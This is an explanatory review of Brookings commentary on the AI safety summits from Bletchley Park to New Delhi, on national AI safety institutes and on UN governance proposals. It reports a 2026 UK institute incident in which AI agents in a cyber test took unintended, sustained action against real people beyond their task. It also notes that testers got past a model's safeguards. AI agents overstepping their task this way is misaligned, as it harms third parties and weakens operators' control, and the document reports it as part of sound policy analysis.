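# Brookings commentary on international AI safety summits and AI safety institutes

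## What are the AI summits and safety institutes, and who at Brookings has written about them?

The international AI summits are meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted the later ones. Governments began setting up AI safety institutes at the time of the first summit. These are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their dangers. The United Nations separately appointed an advisory body on how the world should govern AI. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has published commentary on all three since November 2023.

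### The summits

Britain's AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It aimed to build consensus on the risks of these models and to set out steps for later cooperation, according to Brookings' notice of a public event about the summit. Michelle Donelan, then the British secretary of state for science and technology, defended the narrow agenda at that event, eleven days after the summit closed. In the transcript, Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), she said that the G7, the OECD (an organisation of 38 advanced economies), the United Nations and other forums were already working on AI, but that none of them dealt only with the frontier. More than 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit, and China took part. Participants discussed loss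 of human control over AI, deliberate misuse, and harms to society such as disinformation and bias.

The second summit met in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*. The summit's declaration put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Most countries sent ministers rather than leaders this time, as Joshua Meltzer and Paul Triolo observed in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024).

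France called its meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) described the French agenda as "much broader than just AI safety".

India's AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in the Global South, opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026 under the heading "People, Planet, and Progress". Indian officials wanted to move "from principles to practice", according to Brookings' *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a podcast episode from the summit's second day. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that delegates came from more than 100 countries and that over 20 heads of state attended. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) noted after the summit, in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, that the next one will be in Geneva in 2027.

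Meltzer and Triolo call the summits and safety institutes together the "Bletchley Park process." They describe its goal as a largely voluntary agreement on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI, and how to test and verify what companies do about them.

Several other meetings have similar names and overlapping guest lists. In July 2026, the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva, and China hosted its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Neither belongs to the summit series, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cover both in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, which reviews that summer's meetings together.

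### What a safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and helps develop ways to measure those risks. It usually has no power to regulate. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, gave a reason for this in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, a conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. She said existing regulators already had authority over particular uses of AI, such as decisions on loans and jobs. The frontier models behind those uses were so new, and changing so quickly, that her staff needed to be nimble and focus on research.

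The US Commerce Department announced its AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley Park summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Mark MacCarthy describes the institute's testing in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). A developer first signed an agreement that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Staff then measured what a model could do in areas where its abilities might cause harm, such as biology and cyberattack, and compared the results with those of earlier models. They also tried to get around the developer's safeguards. The institute then published its findings. Such testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

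All of this depended on the developer's consent. An institute without regulatory power can publish an alarming result, but it cannot itself forbid a company to release the model. So when Brookings authors praise the institutes, they are praising a source of information and expertise that leaves enforcement to others.

Britain could start quickly because it already had a Frontier AI Taskforce with money and specialist staff. Donelan told the audience at Brookings that the taskforce had begun evaluating models before the summit, where it gave demonstrations of misuse and loss of control. The government then turned the taskforce into the UK AI Safety Institute.

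By October 2024, Meltzer and Triolo counted institutes in Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France. They wrote that governments had yet to work out how the institutes would operate, share good practice and test frontier models within one framework, and had not agreed on thresholds for unacceptable risk. The European Union fits the definition awkwardly. Its AI Office cooperates with the institutes but belongs to the European Commission, which also oversees compliance with the AI Act, a binding law.

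The institutes cooperate through an international network. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul summit, and its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The initial members were the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reported in 2026 that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China had since established their own institutes.

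Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, according to the Atlantic Council.

### The United Nations advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023, less than a week before the Bletchley Park summit. The idea dates from his 2020 plan for digital cooperation. Carme Artigas and Google executive James Manyika co-chaired the body. Members served in a personal capacity, and the final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), records a majority consensus that did not bind any member to every point.

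In *Governing AI for Humanity*, Nordås (2024) lists the three areas in which Guterres wanted recommendations: the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways of using it to speed up progress on the UN's development goals. The body could only advise. It published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report on 19 September 2024, a few days before UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact. That agreement led to a UN scientific panel on AI and to the Global Dialogue.

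### The Brookings authors

Much of the commentary comes from four people who work together in the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence. Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow at Brookings, co-founded it. Joshua Meltzer is a senior fellow in the Brookings programme on the global economy. Andrea Renda heads the work on global governance and regulation at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Andrew Wyckoff formerly directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation. His background is relevant because he and his co-authors often cite the OECD as an example of an effective forum.

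The Forum is a joint project of Brookings and CEPS. Brookings' *The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* describes its regular private discussions among senior officials from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States, and experts from industry, civil society and universities. All seven governments were also founding members of the network of safety institutes. The authors have turned these discussions into recommendations since 2020. They therefore know the officials' thinking well, but they hear mostly from these seven governments, and neither China nor India has a seat. Outsiders cannot easily check what the group learns because the discussions follow the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may attribute a remark to its speaker.

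Kerry took part, first as a government official and later as a lawyer, in the process that gave a new governance plan to ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that manages internet domain names, after the US government decided to end its ties to the corporation. He and his colleagues use the internet, which has no central governing body, as their model for global AI governance.

Elham Tabassi directs the Brookings initiative on AI and emerging technology. She previously worked at NIST for 26 years, where she became the first chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Her contributions are mostly about technical standards and test methods.

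MacCarthy, a nonresident senior fellow, writes about the American AI safety institute as a domestic policy question. Triolo wrote with Meltzer about the Bletchley Park process. He is a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group and an honorary fellow on China at the Asia Society.

Chinasa Okolo is a computer scientist whose doctoral research examined how AI affects people in the Global South, especially in Africa and India. She attended the Bletchley Park summit and was a Brookings fellow when she interviewed Donelan. By April 2026 she had left to found the organisation Technecultura. She wrote her critique of the New Delhi summit for Brookings as an outside contributor, with Sacha Alanoca of Stanford University.

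### The main pieces in order of date

- **13 November 2023:** Okolo interviews Donelan at Brookings, and then joins Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology on a panel.
- **26 February 2024:** Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Should the UN govern global AI?*, reply to the advisory body's interim report.
- **29 August 2024:** Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, responds to a leaked draft of the final report.
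- **20 September 2024:** Wyckoff, in *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), draws lessons from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that was merging with the OECD's work on AI.
- **4 October 2024 (updated 7 October):** Meltzer and Triolo assess the Bletchley Park process ahead of the Paris summit.
- **10 February 2025:** Kerry and colleagues publish their case for a network of forums on the day the Paris summit opens.
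- **14 March 2025:** MacCarthy urges Congress to make the US institute permanent.
- **17 February 2026:** Brooke Tanner, a Brookings research analyst, interviews Kerry and Tabassi about New Delhi for the Brookings podcast.
- **12 March 2026:** Kerry and Tabassi report on that summit in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).
- **2 April 2026:** Alanoca and Okolo criticise the influence of companies at New Delhi and the exclusion of civil society.
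- **11 August 2026:** Tanner and colleagues, a group of five that includes Kerry, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, survey the summer's meetings.

Unlike the others, the August 2026 piece combines a briefing that the Forum sent to participants before a discussion on 23 July with an anonymous summary of what they said, so an opinion in the summary may belong to a guest rather than to any of the five authors. Its reading list also includes two related Brookings commentaries of 1 July 2026, one by Tom Wheeler on AI standards and the G7 and one by Kerry on the Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic's latest models.

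### Independence and donors

Brookings takes no position of its own in these writings. It states that each of its publications "represents the sole views of its author(s)", and CEPS does the same for the joint paper of February 2025.

Some of the pieces also disclose donations from technology companies. The note to the October 2024 article by Meltzer and Triolo lists only Meta as a donor, and they count Meta's Llama among the frontier models that the institutes exist to assess. The February 2025 paper by Kerry and colleagues lists Meta and Microsoft as donors to Brookings, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donor members of CEPS. In August 2026, the note to the article by Tanner and colleagues listed Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors to Brookings. According to all three notes, the donations did not influence the findings.

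The companies still have a direct interest in the subject. In May 2026 CAISI, the American institute, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These agreements cover models from at least two of the four donors.

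## What did Brookings authors think the summits achieved?

Brookings authors credited the first two summits with making AI model testing a government concern and getting safety promises from companies. They disagree about the later summits. Meltzer and Triolo wrote in October 2024 that success would depend on keeping the focus on safety. The next two hosts, France and India, gave more attention to investment and the spread of AI. Kerry and Tabassi think safety work has continued anyway, through technical work on testing and standards. Alanoca and Okolo think companies have captured the summits and pushed civil society aside.

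### Bletchley Park

In the Brookings transcript of her November 2023 interview with Donelan, Okolo asks the minister to name the summit's successes and failures. Donelan names only successes and returns to three of them. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the safe development of AI. Leading companies had agreed to let governments test new models before release. Governments had also asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on the risks.

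Donelan stressed speed because she expected a new set of models within six months, too soon for every country to pass laws. Roger Cochetti, a contributor to the newspaper *The Hill*, said from the audience that companies want rules partly so that their competitors must follow them too, yet Britain was not asking for a global regulator. Donelan answered that each country would take its own approach and that the summits would bring "some kind of coherence". This does not solve Cochetti's problem, because a company that breaks a voluntary agreement faces no legal penalty. Donelan hoped that publicity would partly make up for this. The companies had published their safety policies for the first time, and her department had published a catalogue of possible safeguards, so that outsiders could compare the two.

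She also defended inviting China, which some had criticized. She thought it naive to discuss the risks without one of the leading AI nations, and she was surprised by how willingly the Chinese delegates took part.

The panel that followed, moderated by Valerie Wirtschafter, was less satisfied. Okolo was glad that ministers, companies and researchers had met. But at a roundtable during the summit, she had complained that nobody was paying attention to the people who label training data and moderate content, many of whom live in the Global South. She likened their situation to colonial extraction and wanted regulation to cover their work.

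Miranda Bogen said that the civil society groups at the summit had publicly called its framing too narrow. She was pleasantly surprised that participants also acknowledged present-day problems. She also thought the summit's timing had led other governments to act sooner. The White House issued an executive order on AI and the G7 published its Hiroshima principles in the same week.

Bogen also worried that participants recognised wider harms to society but talked mostly about technical fixes, such as tests of the models themselves. She mentioned research at Duke University on software that detects sepsis, where much depended on whether hospital staff understood and accepted the system, which a test of the model alone would miss. She also doubted that governments could safely limit their rules to the largest models, because very simple systems can do serious damage and engineers work around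 limits. If the rules begin at 100 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, engineers will build a model with 99 billion.

Meltzer and Triolo, writing eleven months later, had a higher opinion of the technical emphasis. They thought the summit put testing and evaluation "front and center" and gave AI developers a particular responsibility for the safety of their models. They did not discuss the data workers or the hospital staff.

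Opinion outside Brookings was also divided. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the summit "a major diplomatic achievement" and Bengio's scientific panel its most important product. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose staff had helped the British government with parts of the summit and had argued for testing before release, so he was partly judging his own institution's proposals. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* was much harsher. It quotes a Chinese delegate, Wu, who asked for a stronger voice for developing countries in AI governance, much as Okolo had.

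### Seoul

Meltzer and Triolo thought the Seoul summit mattered because it showed that the process would continue. They noted that its documents contained little about next steps on innovation and inclusivity, the two goals that governments had added to safety. They attributed this to the complexity of those subjects, and also took it as a sign of how hard it would be to keep the process focused on safety. They thought that focus "will be key to its success".

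Sixteen technology companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. Each promised to publish a framework for measuring severe risks, to define the thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable", and to hold back any model that crossed them. Meltzer and Triolo compared these promises with two sets from 2023: the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies, and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which they call the OECD code. They found the earlier documents more specific on three points:

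- **Red-teaming**, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- **Watermarking**, which marks content as AI-generated.
- **Transparency reports**, which tell users what a model can and cannot do.

The difference is in the level of detail. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises the commitments, in which the companies do promise to label AI-generated content and report publicly, but only in general terms.

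The thresholds were new, since neither earlier document required them, and Meltzer and Triolo thought they could lead to "a globally harmonized approach". The commitments alone could not produce one, because each of the sixteen companies sets its own thresholds and these could differ. Governments would have to agree on common ones. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement on this the day after the leaders met. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented it as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

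### Did the companies keep their promises?

Meltzer and Triolo expected the companies to publish their frameworks before or during the Paris summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, a review for CSIS, Laura Caroli found that many signatories had complied by then, but that none presented its framework at the event and they showed new products there instead.

Some signatories have not published a safety framework. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty have published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered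 AI that runs on its devices.

The published frameworks also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would reach 54 per cent. Much of the wording was so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Meltzer and Triolo had made the same complaint about the Seoul text.

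### China's half-participation

China signed the Bletchley Declaration and attended the Seoul summit, but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Meltzer and Triolo said the reason was unclear, but suggested that Beijing might be reluctant to join arrangements it saw as promoting a Western view of AI governance.

China's absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration is weak evidence that it was reluctant to take part. Only ten countries and the EU signed, and India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates are also missing, according to the official texts in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers' statement of the following day is stronger evidence, because China did not sign it although many non-Western governments did, including those three, Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. This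 fits Meltzer and Triolo's suggestion of reluctance, though it does not establish the motive.

Zhipu, a Chinese developer, did sign the company commitments. Meltzer and Triolo assumed that Beijing had approved, and called the signature "likely a trial balloon." They thought it let regulators see what happened when a leading Chinese company signed, without committing the government. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and Minimax, have since signed. If it was a trial, it has produced little beyond signatures, since all three companies are on METR's list of those without a framework.

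### Paris

The Paris summit was the first real test of Meltzer and Triolo's criterion, and the official part of the summit failed it. Caroli of CSIS went slightly too far in writing that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the summit's documents, since signatories of the declaration did call for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. But they attached few actions to the phrase. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, found no substantial safety commitments in the declaration, even though Bengio's full report had just appeared. Ministers had also hoped to propose shared thresholds by then, but did not.

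Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the declaration, by Caroli's count. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. A British spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain objected partly because the declaration was too weak, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how seriously governments took safety.

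Meltzer and Triolo had anticipated some of this four months before the Paris summit, when they called the process "somewhat fragile" and described the November 2024 US election as a turning point for US participation. They had also hoped that the summit could show how governments might pursue safety and innovation together. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit's result a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering a request to end the series.

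In Paris, safety moved to the side events, where researchers and civil society groups discussed frontier models and loss of human control. Torchio still thought the summits were the best hope for international coordination on AI safety and wanted Europe to stay involved.

### New Delhi

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign in Paris. China, the EU and every other member of the G7 also signed.

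| Declaration | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (leaders), 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

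The New Delhi figure is approximate because sources differ. Kerry and Tabassi write that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations, while DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) gives a total of 89 signatories.

Kerry and Tabassi suggested that the American signature on the declaration might show that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but the declaration refers only to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The signature supports no stronger conclusion, since the United States gave up very little by signing. IAPS found that the declaration drew much of its language from earlier UN resolutions and omitted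 any reference to frontier AI, which both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations had addressed.

Companies also promised less than before. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve tests in different languages. IAPS called this a retreat from Seoul, where companies had agreed to define intolerable risks. By Meltzer and Triolo's criterion, New Delhi was weaker than Paris on substance, although both governments that had declined to sign the Paris declaration signed this one.

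### Has safety survived or have companies taken over?

Kerry and Tabassi accept that the summits have moved away from safety, and they described New Delhi as more of a trade show than a policy conference. But they headed one part of their commentary "AI safety abides". Their evidence includes a sentence in the declaration that calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational", American guidance from April 2025 that tells federal agencies to prefer safe and secure systems, and continuing work on company reporting under the Hiroshima code. At the summit, they heard panels discuss how new models score so highly on existing tests that the tests no longer measure what the models can do. Kerry and Tabassi thought it would be easier to start by checking whether a model performs its known tasks reliably.

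Most of this work began elsewhere and would have gone on without a summit in New Delhi. It is evidence that safety work persists, but weaker evidence that the summits sustain it. Tabassi herself had proposed a suitable test in the Brookings podcast recorded for the summit, which was whether anything continues after everybody goes home. She had in mind working groups, shared evaluations and funding, and a lasting role for developing countries in technical work. She also listed standards that were still missing: common test methods for governments and buyers, agreement among developers on what to report, and guidance for organisations on systems in use, where she thought many failures happen. Her last point is close to Bogen's at Bletchley.

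In the same podcast, Kerry called existential risks important but "somewhat abstract and longer term", and said that many countries care more about benefiting from AI now. Some of the executives in New Delhi gave shorter timelines. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away, according to IAPS.

Alanoca and Okolo judged the summit by who had influence there. Organisers had opened it to the public for the first time, but kept civil society out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the large technology companies attended. The only all-women panel, where speakers raised these complaints, took place in a distant room during the last session of the last day. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo argue that companies can define words such as "sovereignty"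 and "regulation" to suit themselves when no critics are present. One claim that went unchallenged, they say, was Altman's remark that training a human also takes a lot of energy.

They give specific evidence of exclusion, but they base their larger charge of "corporate capture" mainly on the agenda and other critics' views. They do not trace any passage in the declaration to a company's influence.

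Kerry and Tabassi write that India opened its summit to 300,000 people, while Alanoca and Okolo give 600,000 recorded participants. Neither pair explains its figure. Both figures far exceed the attendance of about 1,000 in Paris, but they don't measure how many visitors had any part in the negotiations.

Kerry and Tabassi cite AI Safety Connect, a group that held discussions around the summit, as one sign that safety remains an active topic. Alanoca and Okolo list it among the side events where people gather when the main agenda has no room for them. These views are compatible, since safety specialists still meet at the summits but have little effect on what governments sign there.

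Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers of the 2027 summit in Geneva to involve civil society in designing the agenda and to help participants with visas and costs. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of the AI industry, asked in an essay before the New Delhi summit whether civil society should attend at all, given that the strongest campaigns against AI companies are national or local.

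### Managed interdependence

Kerry and Tabassi went to New Delhi with a proposal on AI sovereignty, a country's ability to make its own decisions about the AI it uses. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue that almost no country can own the whole AI "stack", from minerals and electricity through chips and data centres to models and applications. They recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government first maps its foreign dependencies at each layer. It then invests where it can improve its position within three to five years, and reduces the remaining risk by using several suppliers, forming alliances and adopting technical standards that make it easier to switch.

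Kratsios made a similar point in New Delhi. He called complete self-containment "unrealistic for any country", according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and offered American technology as the route to autonomy. Kerry and Tabassi welcomed his attention to partners' needs. Alanoca and Okolo distrust such offers, arguing that sovereignty becomes "a marketing opportunity" if a government builds essential services on a private system it cannot audit. The sovereignty report partly addresses this concern by advising countries without their own frontier models to build independent capacity to evaluate models made elsewhere.

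## What did they think AI safety institutes were for, and have the institutes lasted?

Brookings authors wanted the institutes to give governments and the public reliable knowledge of what AI models can do. The British and American institutes have survived under new names, and the American one now has testing agreements with more companies than in 2024. But the institutes still lack many of the shared standards that Meltzer and Triolo thought they needed. MacCarthy's plan for a permanent American institute depends on Congress.

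In their 2024 Brookings paper, Meltzer and Triolo called the institutes "the most concrete outcome from the Bletchley Park process so far". By then, the American and British institutes had signed a memorandum committing them to collaborate, and the American institute had begun technical cooperation with the EU's AI Office. Britain had released Inspect, an open-source platform for testing models, and Singapore had published a testing framework and toolkit.

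Meltzer and Triolo thought a global network would need common thresholds and a common testing framework, which governments had not yet agreed on, as well as a way to verify what developers do about risks. Without common tests, two institutes may get results that they cannot compare. Without a common threshold, they may get the same result but disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release. They also have to take a developer's word that its safeguards work if they cannot verify it.

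### MacCarthy's case for a permanent institute

The American institute was at risk when MacCarthy wrote his March 2025 commentary for Brookings. President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it, and the institute existed only on a temporary basis. MacCarthy wanted the administration to keep the institute and Congress to write it into law.

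MacCarthy argues that AI companies competing to release more capable models may neglect safeguards against serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. He says governments should therefore give companies a financial reason to be careful. He thinks the best way is a voluntary testing body that tells companies and the public what a model can do and how well its developer has controlled the foreseeable risks. Customers can then choose trustworthy models, and developers who invest in safeguards gain business. He thinks testing also helps American companies to lead, because untrustworthy products "scare away" customers.

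Private firms can test models too, but MacCarthy argues that only a government agency has the authority to bring everyone together to agree on which risks to measure and how. The institute had already formed a consortium of more than 280 organisations for this purpose.

MacCarthy wanted the institute to test and rank frontier models, as NIST has done with facial recognition software since 2017. Developers submit their software voluntarily, NIST ranks it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, and buyers use the rankings to compare brands. He also wanted the institute to have permanent legal authority, adequate funding and a staff of "well-compensated, nonpartisan technical experts".

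He also described the institute's work so far. In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 19 November it published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. By MacCarthy's account, the model was more capable than before in every area, and the testers got past its safeguards with publicly available methods. On 18 December the institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which covered the same areas except safeguards. o1 did better than the comparison models in some areas and worse in others.

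Both evaluations took place before release, but the results came out thirteen days after OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, so the model's first customers could not have used them.

MacCarthy's other example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had matched OpenAI's o1 at what seemed a fraction of the cost. The security firm Enkrypt AI reported that R1 was more likely than comparable American models to produce harmful material and malicious code. MacCarthy called the report a public service to businesses considering the model. The example is good evidence that buyers can learn something useful from independent tests, but weaker evidence for a government institute, because a private firm did the testing.

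He was cautious about how much danger the models posed at the time. He cited a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which gave some evidence that language models helped unskilled attackers with biological weapons no more than the internet did. He expected this could change as models improved.

### Is loss of control a distraction?

MacCarthy called the possibility that out-of-control AI will destroy humanity a "speculative and distracting risk". He thought the phrase "AI safety" made people imagine conscious machines with superhuman powers, and that such fears distracted policymakers from weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. He therefore welcomed Britain's decision to replace "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. He did not argue that loss of control was impossible, or estimate how likely it was.

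Since then, the British institute has had a small loss of control itself. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test, beyond what the task called for. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the field in which agents acted in ways their operators had not intended during evaluations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations.

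The incident undermines MacCarthy's division between realistic risks and science fiction. He lists cyberattack as a real risk, and here an agent's unintended behaviour created that risk. The agents did not need consciousness or superhuman powers to act in ways their operators did not intend. They misused their internet access in only a small number of runs, however, and the incident does not show that AI will destroy humanity, which is the claim MacCarthy was arguing against.

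American politicians have also begun to take the problem seriously. In September 2026, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were proposing AI legislation amid concern that developers were losing control of frontier models. In December, the White House announced that six AI companies would publish plans for internal controls. The controls are meant partly to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

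### Have the institutes lasted?

The Trump administration kept the American institute but has renamed it twice. In June 2025 it became CAISI, stayed within NIST, and became the industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research, as NIST (2025) told its advisers. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" (SI) is the administration's term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming is little evidence of a change in its work.

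The centre's leadership has been less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

MacCarthy had urged Congress to pass a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had promised to reintroduce. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House and the Senate would still have to pass the bill, which would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

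The committee did not settle how much funding the centre should get. Congress had provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on the number of technical experts it could hire. No committee member voted against making the centre permanent, but it is still far from MacCarthy's adequately funded, well-staffed agency.

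Britain's institute has kept the name it took in February 2025. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with developers on better practices, which could later inform formal standards. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. In this respect its role has not changed since Meltzer and Triolo noted that the institutes were not regulators.

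The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. In February 2026 it still had the ten members it launched with, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The American centre's stated aims in the network include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". This makes the network an unlikely route to cooperation with China, which Meltzer and Triolo had considered one of the critical questions for the process.

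### Can voluntary testing reward safer companies?

MacCarthy's incentive works only if developers submit their models and buyers see results that matter to them. Developers have been submitting models. The American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see everything the models can do.

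Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can decline, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

Buyers have gained less from this than the government has. The May agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST said they would give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and encourage developers to improve their products, but it did not promise to publish the results. In September 2026, a group of organisations was still asking the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the framework to write good laws and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

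The centre does publish some findings. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, so the government itself now does the kind of testing that MacCarthy praised Enkrypt for. DeepSeek released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so others can test it without the company's help. For a closed model, the centre needs the developer's cooperation, and a developer that expects an embarrassing report has a reason to refuse.

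The comparison with facial recognition also has a weakness. A police force or airport that buys facial recognition software wants it to be accurate, so a ranking by accuracy rewards the better product. A company that buys an AI model to write software may not care whether the model could also help somebody make a weapon, since the possible victims are mostly not the model's buyers. MacCarthy's argument therefore works better for faults that hurt the buyer, such as insecure code or unreliable answers, than for the national security risks he wanted the institute to concentrate on.

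Information for customers also cannot prevent harm from a model that is not yet on sale. The British institute wrote in October 2026 that risks were now emerging earlier, during the development of AI systems.

Voluntary testing can still do some good without publicity, because a developer may fix a flaw that the testers find. But whether it does depends on its goodwill or its relations with the government, not on the market pressure MacCarthy described.

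### The missing standards

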